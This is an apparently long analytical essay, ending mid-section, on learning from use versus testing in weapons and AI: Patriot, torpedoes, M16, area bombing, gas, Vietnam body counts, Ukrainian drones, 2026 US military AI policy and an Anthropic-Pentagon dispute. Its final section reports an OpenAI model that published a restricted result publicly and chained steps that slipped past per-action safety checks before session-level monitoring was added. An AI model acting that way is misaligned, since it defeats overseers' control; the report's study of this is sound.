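The corrected software may have come closer to arriving in time than GAO's dates suggest. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, says the software tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO says the software reached Dhahran on the 26th. Both dates may be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran after arriving in the country.

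Installing new software also meant shutting down a battery for at least one or two hours, and the Army made six software changes during the conflict. A commander expecting Scuds would have had good reason to put off a change that sounded minor. The engineers did regard this one as minor, and the Patriot office later said it had given the change no significance because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". Any shutdown would also have reset the clock, so installing even an unrelated update would have protected the battery for the next several hours.

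The last step to fail was delivery of the software. Even if it had arrived in time, or the crew had known to restart the computer, the soldiers at Dhahran might not have survived. Army investigators thought the clock error was the most likely explanation but said they would never know for certain, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

### What cheap tests would have found

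Testers could have found most of these faults, so they don't support the best argument for learning from use, which is that some faults are too rare or too strange for testing to find. All eight torpedoes fired in the Australian net tests ran deep, so one accurately measured shot would have been enough to reveal a problem. If seven in ten square hits fail, as in Lockwood's drop test, three drops have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one dud. An endurance run would have exposed the Patriot's clock error. The Army's panel said that adequate tests would have shown what ball powder did to the M16's rate of fire before anyone decided to use the powder.

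Premature explosions would have been more expensive to find by live firing. The Navy would have needed to fire about 30 torpedoes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one if the submariners' estimate was correct, or about 150 if the Bureau's was. Cox puts the price of a torpedo at about $160,000 in today's money, so 150 would have cost $24 million, still less than a fifth of the cost of the 800 torpedoes the Navy fired before the net tests.

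The Navy also had a much cheaper option, because its crews were already sending practice torpedoes under ships. The Bureau admits in its history that these exercises could have provided many tests of the magnetic exploder if it had given the fleet the device earlier. Corrosion in the M16's chamber would probably have been the slowest fault to reproduce, since it took time and a damp climate to develop.

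Japan's navy shows what more testing could achieve. According to Cox, it fired live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and its torpedoes were reliable. Developing its best torpedo took from the early 1920s until 1935 and involved several accidental explosions, but the Japanese found their mistakes before they had to use it in combat.

Trials can also correct a wrong lesson drawn from experience. The Mark 13, an American aircraft torpedo, often broke when it hit the water, so the Navy told pilots to drop it from low altitude at low speed. Tests after the Battle of Midway in June 1942 showed that the angle of entry mattered more. Slow, low drops damaged the torpedo more because it landed flat, and they made the aircraft easier to shoot down.

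More testing alone would not have been enough, because officials dismissed test results much as they dismissed complaints from the field. The Bureau explained away the muddy torpedoes of 1938, and the Army carried on after Colt's warning in 1964. The problems became hard to ignore only after Tinosa's failed attack and the soldiers' letters to Congress. Failures in use are harder to dismiss, which is a real advantage of learning from use, but they also do more harm. An institution that cannot accept bad news from its own testers is poorly suited to relying on this way of learning.

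In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, told Newport that much of its wartime work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device as standard until it had passed tests under conditions as close as possible to battle.

The Army was slower to apply this lesson to the M16. It changed the buffer, a part that slows the mechanism, and began chrome-plating the chamber, but its panel admitted that the Army had made both changes without tests showing they would help. Both later proved effective in independent trials. In the Panama trials, rifles with the new chamber also misfired more often when they used ball powder, because carbon built up around the firing pin.

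## When did learning in war make the harm greater?

Feedback helps people get better at whatever they are trying to do. American submariners and riflemen needed weapons that worked, so each repair helped at least their own side. But when people are trying to burn a city, feedback helps them burn more of it.

Learning added to the harm in several ways. Bomber commands that could not hit factories switched to targets they could hit. In the First World War, the makers of gas and of gas masks kept responding to each other. In Vietnam, American officers worked to raise a number that was a poor guide to winning.

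### The Butt Report and the bombing of cities

When the Second World War began, RAF Bomber Command had little besides its crews' accounts to judge a raid by. By 1941 it was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims.

The Butt Report of 18 August 1941 examined night raids in June and July and found that, of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles. Senior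 RAF officers disputed the statistics, but postwar studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

Britain looked for a better way to reach the factories and also chose a larger target. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. In practice this meant bombing whole urban areas.

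At first Bomber Command could not reliably hit cities either. It attacked Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen that April, and photographs rarely showed the target, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*. Radio navigation aids, ground-mapping radar and specialist crews who marked the target then made the bombing more accurate. In 1941 better accuracy might have spared civilians who lived away from a factory, but by 1945 Bomber Command was using it to bomb cities. At Dresden that February, one group of bombers used a football stadium as its aiming point and timed each aircraft's run from there so that the bombs fanned out across the city. Allied area bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians.

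The Butt Report was one of several causes of this change. In the summer of 1940 Britain had made plans to bomb cities, and that December it attacked the centre of Mannheim in retaliation for German raids. Heavy losses in daylight had already pushed Bomber Command into flying at night, when small targets were hard to find. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany for much of this period.

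The RAF also had an institutional interest. Other commanders thought the bombers were using up resources their own forces needed. In March 1942 Cherwell circulated a paper in favour of destroying German housing. It delighted the head of the RAF, Sir Charles Portal, because it helped him defend the bomber force. The paper helped sustain the policy but cannot have started it, because it came six weeks after the directive.

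Both sides of the argument drew on Britain's experience of German bombing. In a September 1941 study, the RAF extrapolated from the damage to British cities that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Portal thought such a force could win the war in six months. A. V. Hill, a scientist and Member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in February 1942 that Britain had lost about as much production in the worst month of German bombing as it had over the Easter holidays. Hill's measure, lost production, was closer to what mattered for winning the war than the damage used in the RAF study.

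### Fire raids on Japan

American bombing changed in a similar way in about four months. From November 1944, B-29s based in the Mariana Islands attacked Japanese aircraft factories, mostly with high explosive dropped from high altitude. Japan had only about seven days of clear sky a month, and the jet stream made aiming hard. General Curtis LeMay took command in January 1945 after his predecessor lost the job over poor results, and he knew the same could happen to him. On 6 March he complained that his command was getting plenty of press attention although it had not "really accomplished a hell of a lot in bombing results", according to *Urban Area Attacks*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

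His solution drew heavily on testing. In 1943 the Army Air Forces dropped incendiary bombs on replicas of German and Japanese houses at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and found that the M69, a small napalm bomb, was particularly good at starting uncontrollable fires. Trial raids on Japanese cities followed, and the early ones did little damage. On 25 February 172 bombers destroyed almost 28,000 buildings in Tokyo, and LeMay's staff concluded that the planes had still bombed from too high an altitude.

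For the next raid, LeMay sent the bombers in at night, one by one, at 5,000 to 7,000 feet. Flying low and out of formation saved fuel, and he removed most of the guns, so each aircraft could carry twice its usual bomb load. His intelligence officers warned that he could lose 70 per cent of the force.

On the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, 279 American bombers dropped 1,665 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo in less than three hours. According to Sams (2015), in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*, the raid burned 16 square miles of the city, killed more than 100,000 people and left a million homeless. All the earlier raids on Tokyo together had killed 1,292 people. Other common estimates of the deaths in the March raid start at about 90,000. The Tokyo police produced a precise count during the war, but Searle (2023), in *The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945*, considers it almost certainly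 too low. The Americans lost 14 aircraft and 96 airmen.

LeMay's command ran trials, measured the results, and found and corrected the faults in its tactics within two weeks. This is a more impressive example of learning than most of the repairs to Allied weapons. The new tactics then became standard for the B-29s until the end of the war.

The tactics alone do not explain the number of deaths. *Perdition*, an article on the raid of 13 to 14 April, reports that 327 bombers dropped 2,120 tons on Tokyo that night and burned 11.4 square miles, but killed 2,459 people. In March, gusts of at least 45 miles per hour had spread the fires through one of the most crowded districts in the world, and many residents had stayed to fight them. By April people presumably knew to run. A commander who judged raids by the area burned would have considered the two fairly similar successes.

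### Gas and gas masks

Both sides learned from gas warfare. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards French and Algerian soldiers, who had no protection. Those who could escape fled, leaving a gap of about four miles in the line. But the German command had regarded the attack largely as an experiment and had few reserves ready. The Germans gained some ground but did not take Ypres, and they had shown their enemies how the weapon worked.

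Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cotton pads, and within months they had chemically treated hoods. In September the British released chlorine of their own at Loos, where some drifted back over their trenches. In December the Germans used phosgene against the British. It is more lethal than chlorine and harder to notice, and its victims may feel well for hours before they collapse. The British had expected phosgene and had begun treating their hoods to protect against it. During 1916 they introduced a better mask, which drew air through a box of charcoal and other chemicals.

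Gas masks had become good enough by 1917 that it made sense to attack the rest of the body. That July the Germans began firing shells of mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the eyes and lungs and can contaminate the ground for days. The French had their own mustard gas by June 1918 and the British by September.

The usual estimates for the whole war are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 deaths. More than half of those deaths were Russian, and the Russian figures are very uncertain. On these estimates, gas accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. Mustard gas injured very large numbers of soldiers but killed only a few per cent of them.

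There is little evidence that gas gave either side a lasting advantage. It worked best when it was new, and the other side responded each time with a defence, a copy of the weapon or both. The best example of a military gain is probably March 1918, when German gas shells helped silence British artillery at the start of a major offensive. The Germans broke through but still lost the war, and by then both sides had to fight in masks.

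Each decision made some sense for the army that took it. An army that learned to make phosgene was better off than one that had only chlorine, as long as its enemy did not adapt. No range test could have measured the enemy's response, though a staff officer in 1915 could have guessed that British and French chemists would be able to develop one. Learning about masks saved many lives, but it also gave the other side a reason to look for something that masks would not stop.

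### The body count in Vietnam

Rosen warned that armed forces learn badly when they measure the wrong thing. In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner developed a theory of how this affects their decisions. He argues that a modern battlefield produces more information than anyone can assess, so organisations reduce it to a few figures. He calls these figures dominant indicators and says they "represent an organization's central measure of performance" (quoted in Daddis, *No Sure Victory*, 2009).

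In Gartner's theory, organisations react mainly when the indicator they judge themselves by starts changing faster. Suppose a navy judges itself by the number of ships it loses each month. If losses go from 10 to 20 to 30, they are rising steadily, and the navy will probably keep its strategy. It is more likely to change strategy if losses go from 10 to 20 to 40, because the rise is accelerating.

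The body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported in Vietnam, looks like an obvious example. American strategy relied partly on attrition, which meant making the communists lose soldiers faster than they could replace them. Officers called the moment when this began the crossover point. The war had no front lines, so commanders could not measure progress by the ground they took and counted bodies instead.

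MACV, the American military headquarters in Vietnam, pressed unit commanders to report high counts of enemy dead, and failing to do so hurt an officer's chances of promotion, according to Moïse in *The War in Numbers*. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers or made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that superiors would radio after a battle and tell him to invent a figure if he had none.

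Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, attributes the appeal of this measure to short field commands. Officers usually held one for six or twelve months, which was long enough to kill people but not to build roads or win support for the South Vietnamese government. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but found only 748 weapons. The ratio of nearly 15 reported dead to each weapon suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. Officials responsible for winning over the countryside were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but Ewell received a promotion and a larger command.

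Askonas describes the use of body counts as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same thing happened after American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols in 1964 by how many fishing boats they searched. Moïse reports that the crews responded by patrolling where fishing boats were most crowded rather than where they were most likely to find the enemy. The same problem is a concern with AI systems that developers train on users' approval.

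Gartner's theory fits the evidence from headquarters less well. Askonas counts more than 180 measures that MACV collected, and Daddis says that treating the body count as the Army's only measure is too simple. In 1966, for example, General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, also had goals for the number of people living in secure areas and the number of enemy bases denied to the Vietcong. In a 1974 survey, 55 per cent of the Army generals who had served in Vietnam called the kill ratio misleading. Daddis uses Gartner's idea to reach almost the opposite conclusion, that MACV failed because it never found a suitable dominant indicator. It "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing", because it had no agreed strategy for deciding which figures mattered.

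Gartner could reply that different parts of a government use different indicators, a point in Blackwell's summary of the book. This fits Vietnam, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since somebody will nearly always have been watching a figure that matches the decision. Friedman (2013) objects in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment* that Gartner shows his model predicts behaviour better than two other models of imperfect organisations but does not say what a rational assessment would have looked like. Without that, it is hard to tell how much damage the dominant indicators did. The theory seems to describe battalion commanders in Vietnam fairly well but their headquarters rather badly.

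The total body count may have been roughly accurate. Askonas thinks it was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, because the largest share came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful. Moïse thinks false claims were common but were offset by at least as many enemy deaths that nobody could count. Moïse's explanation is more convincing, since troops could seldom inspect an area after it was bombed. In either case, a roughly accurate total did not make the individual reports honest or stop officers from chasing high counts.

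Even a perfect count of the dead would not have been enough for a strategy of attrition, because MACV also needed to know how many soldiers the enemy had and how many more were coming. Its leaders resisted bad news about those numbers. In 1967 its intelligence chief wanted to raise the estimates of guerrillas and militia by more than 50 per cent and roughly double the figure for political workers. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. In October MACV dropped the militia and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852. At the end of January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV estimated that there were 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops in the South. By July it admitted that there had been 93,501.

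The enemy could also control its own losses. Operation Attleboro in late 1966 reportedly inflicted 1,016 casualties on a Vietcong division, which then stopped fighting and withdrew towards Cambodia. Once the Americans left, the Vietcong came back, and they still had their political hold on the villages.

### Would more testing have changed these decisions?

The firebombing of Japan was mostly a matter of strategy, which no amount of testing would have changed. American planners estimated in 1943 that incendiary attacks on Japan's six largest cities would kill more than 500,000 people. Their plan already included a switch from factories to cities about halfway through the campaign, which they expected to be in March 1945. LeMay decided how to carry out the raids and exactly when to start, but he did not invent the aim. The tests at Dugway helped make the raids deadlier, and more tests would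 probably have done the same.

Friedman offers a different defence of commanders who persist with a failing strategy. Attrition is cumulative, so an enemy that has not yet given up may still be closer to giving up than before, and a rational commander can become more optimistic while continuing to fail. People usually think of learning as more like playing a slot machine, where each loss is a reason to expect less from the next pull.

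Suppose a general believes the enemy will give up after between 100,000 and 500,000 deaths, with every number in that range equally likely. At the start, the general expects to need 300,000. If the enemy is still fighting after 300,000 deaths, the breaking point must lie between 300,000 and 500,000, so the general now expects to need another 100,000. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the assumed upper limit of 500,000, and battlefield reports cannot show the limit is wrong until the dead exceed it. In Vietnam, American leaders badly underestimated how many deaths the communists would accept. Friedman cites the political scientist John Mueller's finding that the communists suffered more than almost any other insurgent movement in history. A field trial could not have measured how many deaths they would accept, but it could have shown how rewarding officers for body counts would affect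 their reports.

The argument that testing was irrelevant is weakest for Britain. Before the war, the RAF could have tested how well its crews found targets at night, although it is hard to know whether the results would have led to a smaller bomber force or an earlier decision to bomb cities. The case for area bombing also rested on forecasts that people could check, and some did. Blackett said Cherwell's paper overestimated the bombing's potential effect by 600 per cent. Sir Henry Tizard, another leading government scientist, expected about 7,000 bombers instead of Cherwell's 10,000 and thought only a quarter of their bombs would land on target.

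The Cabinet asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, to look into the dispute. In May 1942 he reported that, if Russia held out, he doubted Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing. Germany fought on for three years. The government had heard the better estimates before most of the bombing, but preferred the ones that justified the force it was already building.

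## How are armed forces fielding AI now, and what has use taught them?

In Ukraine, each side changes its drones within weeks in response to the other, much as the makers of gas and gas masks did in the First World War. In January 2026 the United States adopted a policy meant to bring similar speed to its military use of AI, from office software to planning air strikes.

Armed forces can learn from use much more easily with drones than with target lists. A drone pilot whose screen goes blank knows at once that something has failed, but an officer who approves the wrong target may never find out.

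### How drone crews and engineers learn in Ukraine

Pilots steer many small attack drones by live video, which requires a radio link. The enemy can jam that link, and satellite navigation signals too, by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The drone's makers can respond by switching frequencies, fitting a better antenna or letting software take over part of the flight. These fixes work until the enemy adapts its jammers. *The Quick and the Dead*, a report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports that electronic warfare, communication networks, flight profiles and payloads in Ukraine all change over weeks rather than years. A trial at home can show whether a drone resists the jamming its makers know about, but not how it will cope with a jammer the enemy has only just introduced.

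*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, describes how Ukraine fields and updates technology quickly. Developers work close to the units that use their products and send out software updates under fire. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, moves civilian products such as drones and image recognition software into combat within weeks. Charities such as Come Back Alive raise money from the public and can meet a particular need at the front within days. Ukrainian crews may be able to show engineers what went wrong, unlike American submariners in 1942, who had to convince a distant bureau that their torpedoes were at fault.

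The same approach worked at sea. According to Clark and colleagues, teams of operators and engineers used data from each engagement to revise the hulls, payloads and software of Ukraine's naval drones. With these drones, a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports.

In early 2025 Ukrainian forces began using the Bumblebee, a drone that can carry out the last part of an attack by itself. By that spring, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights. Jamming near the target is presumably less effective against them, because they no longer need a pilot by then. Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to hand more of the attack to software, whether or not anyone has decided this is a good idea.

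Russia learns from the same fighting. Its engineers examined captured Bumblebees and praised their components. Russian crews using the Lancet, a drone that explodes on its target, report problems directly to its manufacturer, ZALA. When they complained about short range, weak warheads or vulnerable communications, Ruzic says, ZALA's engineers responded within weeks. Later Lancets had better antennas, more powerful warheads and clearer video.

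The evidence that these changes were fast is better than the evidence that they were effective. The Lancet's 77.7 per cent hit rate is a Russian claim, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to check how often the weapon fails.

Western companies now go to Ukraine to test their systems in conditions they cannot reproduce at home. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to try out their systems in combat through its Test in Ukraine scheme. German contractors send software updates straight to the front. Luke Pollard, the British minister for defence readiness, called the country "a laboratory for war" and wanted equipment purchases to take two years instead of six.

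Ruzic doubts that other countries could copy the whole Ukrainian system in peacetime. Ukrainians accept its risks because they are fighting for their country's survival. Armies elsewhere could still adopt parts of it, such as placing engineers with the units they supply.

### The American strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", give AI to its users, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

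The memorandum sets a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes a supplier's ability to support this a main criterion for future purchases. Hegseth justifies the hurry by saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not estimate either risk.

He also orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. The wording is ambiguous, but Hegseth evidently counts some testing requirements among the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". In a speech quoted by Air University, the Air Force's college system, he said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute.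 The law on operational testing of major weapons therefore still applies, but a language model that staff add to existing planning software may not count as one.

The 30-day target is less reckless than it may sound, because by day 30 the developer has tested the model and many members of the public have used it, so some of its faults will be known. But most of those people will have wanted help with tasks like writing essays and computer code. Their experience is a poor guide to how it will rank targets, especially when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

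The strategy also applies the same target to very different uses. One of its seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Hegseth's claim about risk is plausible for GenAI.mil, where a bad answer usually wastes somebody's time, but much harder to defend for Agent Network.

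Hegseth wants officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how many people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. None of these measures directly counts errors, so the department risks measuring the wrong thing, as Rosen warned. An office whose funding depends on high use also has little reason to report that its staff should stop using a model.

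The seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary, reported in August that the department had missed that deadline and had not said how the projects were going. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later officials were still setting deadlines for establishing it.

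President Trump put more emphasis on testing in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. He told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but also to test them rigorously. He gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and told officials to plan a test range for military AI.

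Kane and Chaudhry object that the president put no office in charge of making sure the systems are reliable and directed no funding to the work. The first complaint is a little harsh, since he gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to produce standard test methods. The second is fair because the test range, for example, depends on Congress for money.

### Fewer people to check the tests

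While the department was speeding up, it also shrank the office that checks its weapons tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work there, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

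The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It oversaw 173 weapon programmes, then dropped 90 of them, some because they had been cancelled or merged and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian rose from about 1.6 to 2.8.

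In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's remaining staff said they had been given too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff have a stake in enlarging the office, but they also know best what material they no longer have time to read.

Former officials were less worried when the cuts were announced. They told Defense One that the department might get worse second opinions but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). The armed services still conduct the tests, and the office mainly reviews their plans and results.

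The history of the Mark 14 torpedo suggests that second opinions are worth having. A small independent office could have caught the error in Newport's depth recorder, but only if it had someone who understood torpedoes and had time to visit.

The department's fastest-moving programmes get the least oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Two years earlier, it had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

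A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts that February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). By August the testing office had also taken all its public reports off its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter of protest from two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross. Without those reports, outsiders are less likely to notice a fault that an overworked official has missed.

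### Testing close to the unit

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the old way of testing could not keep up with AI even with plenty of staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports his argument. The Air Force used to upgrade its software in large blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of trials. AI may need an update within hours or days, particularly in a war, because an enemy will be trying to corrupt it. Sending each update back to a central test site would take too long.

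Shanahan therefore suggests training some members of each unit to test AI where it is used. They might wear a special patch, like graduates of the Air Force Weapons School. He presents the proposal as unfinished, and he does not want to skip testing. He warns that if the department fields systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, it will discover their faults in battle.

By the rule of three, a unit that flies an updated drone 30 times without a failure can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about 10 per cent of flights. Thirty flights are enough to catch an update that makes the drone useless against local jamming, but far too few to catch a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights. After the next update, the unit can rely on the old results only if it has reason to think that little has changed. Shanahan's proposal therefore suits common, obvious faults, while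 rarer ones would still need simulation or a larger test programme.

Simulation can mislead too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a program for aerial dogfights that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. It then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could take over. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said that many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the developers made the pilots switch the program off. It isn't clear whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or just alarming, but a program is of little use if pilots switch it off. DARPA learned this without a war because it tested the program in real flight between the simulator and combat.

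Wallin concluded that developers should involve pilots and other users much earlier. He also worried about too much process and said the military should test a personnel system by different standards from a weapon. The January strategy would be more convincing if it made that distinction.

These writers disagree mostly about what has to happen before an update reaches the troops. Clark and colleagues want updates to arrive within hours, but only after engineers have tested them against simulated attacks. Ruzic puts more trust in combat. He wants American observers to collect data on new systems in allies' wars and ethics boards to decide within 72 hours, and he would require battlefield proof before mass production. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to be able to evaluate a system before deploying it. They argue that rushing can defeat its own purpose, because soldiers stop using a system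 when it fails in ways nobody warned them about.

Ruzic is right that a laboratory cannot reproduce an enemy who adapts. But he also wants the department to judge weapons by their cost per "confirmed" effect, such as a target destroyed, and to pay contractors on the same basis. This could repeat a mistake from Vietnam by giving contractors a reason to inflate their counts, as officers had when their promotion depended on the body count.

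His example also shows how much the result depends on the share of munitions that succeed. He compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one, which assumes that the munition always succeeds. If only one in five did, each target would cost $150,000, and the munition's cost advantage would fall from ten times to two.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

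The United States used a commercial language model on a large scale in its campaign against Iran in early 2026, less than two months after Hegseth signed the strategy. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Citing The Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry report that the system helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, according to a recent book about it.

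At that pace, people have little time to check each target. If 100 analysts shared the work around the clock, each examining one target at a time, they could spend 2.4 hours on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than half an hour at 5,000. If 1 per cent of the targets were uncaught mistakes, there would be 10 a day at the lower rate and 50 at the higher.

Kane and Chaudhry also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough scrutiny. A language model can present a target in fluent prose with precise coordinates, which may make a weak case look strong. A human approval step does not help much if the person nearly always approves.

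None of the published figures on the pace of the campaign measures mistakes, so they cannot show whether any wrong strike came from the software, the data or a human decision. Each cause needs a different fix. If the model misread a photograph, engineers may need to change the model. If the photograph was years old, a better model might make the same mistake, so the records need updating. If an officer ignored a warning, commanders need to review training and how much time officers have. Investigators can tell these causes apart only with the kind of logs Kreps called for.

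Armed forces also need a reason to investigate. Cameras on British bombers in 1941 could show that the bombs had missed. A modern missile that hits the exact building it was aimed at looks like a success from the air, even if it was the wrong building. The correction may have to come from people on the ground, who may have been killed and have no direct way to report to the operators. Armed forces can therefore use AI for thousands of strikes and learn a lot about producing targets faster but little about how often the targets are wrong.

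### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By the time of the Iran campaign, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. One issue was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and wanted to keep its limits on this use.

The department's position was mainly about authority. In the January strategy, Hegseth required models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. He came closest to discussing reliability when he said that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". In June the White House went further, telling agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depended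 on, or substantially change it without the government's approval.

The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions. A government has good reason not to let a supplier decide during a war which lawful missions its equipment may support. But the authority to use a weapon does not make it reliable, and a manufacturer that knows of a weakness ought to say so. Colt was right to warn the Army about ball powder, even though the Army was entitled to choose its ammunition.

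It is also hard to say how reliable an autonomous weapon needs to be, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses this disagreement. A drone that steers itself for the last stretch towards a vehicle its pilot chose only has to track one object, while a system that searches a town for enemy fighters has to identify who is a fighter. Good results from thousands of those drone flights would be very weak evidence about the reliability of the search system.

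On reliability, Anthropic seems to have the stronger case, at least for weapons that choose among people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake. If the department replaces the model every time a better one comes out, testers may have to repeat the trials each time. Learning the error rate from combat would mean accepting the deaths that the trials were meant to prevent, and in many cases nobody would recognise the error.

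Anthropic's refusal could not keep other companies' models out of such weapons. On 1 May, after the dispute, the department went from allowing one company's advanced models on its most secret networks to allowing those of eight. Kane and Chaudhry say that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models accordingly.

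## When has using AI systems exposed problems early enough to fix them?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can watch how people use it and switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas an army that finds a fault in a rifle has to reach every soldier who carries one. OpenAI and Anthropic each switched off a model in 2026 and later restored it with new safeguards. These are among the best examples so far of finding an AI system's faults through use and fixing them before they did serious harm. But the public never had access to OpenAI's model, and people still disagree about whether the fault in Anthropic's was dangerous.

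### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong and how OpenAI responded.

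Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes it acted outside its limits. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share a result only inside the company, but it published the result on a public website. In another, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but led towards an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's evaluations had missed this behaviour, and many of the usual safety controls check only one action at a time.

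OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- Staff built new tests from the failures they had seen.
- They trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because they had found that its memory for them got worse.
- They added a monitoring system that reviews a whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- They made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see what the model had done.

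To check the monitoring, staff replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later, on 20 July, that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

All five steps of the feedback loop worked here. The last step was easy because OpenAI didn't have to update customers or recall copies of the model.

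### Does the case support iterative deployment?

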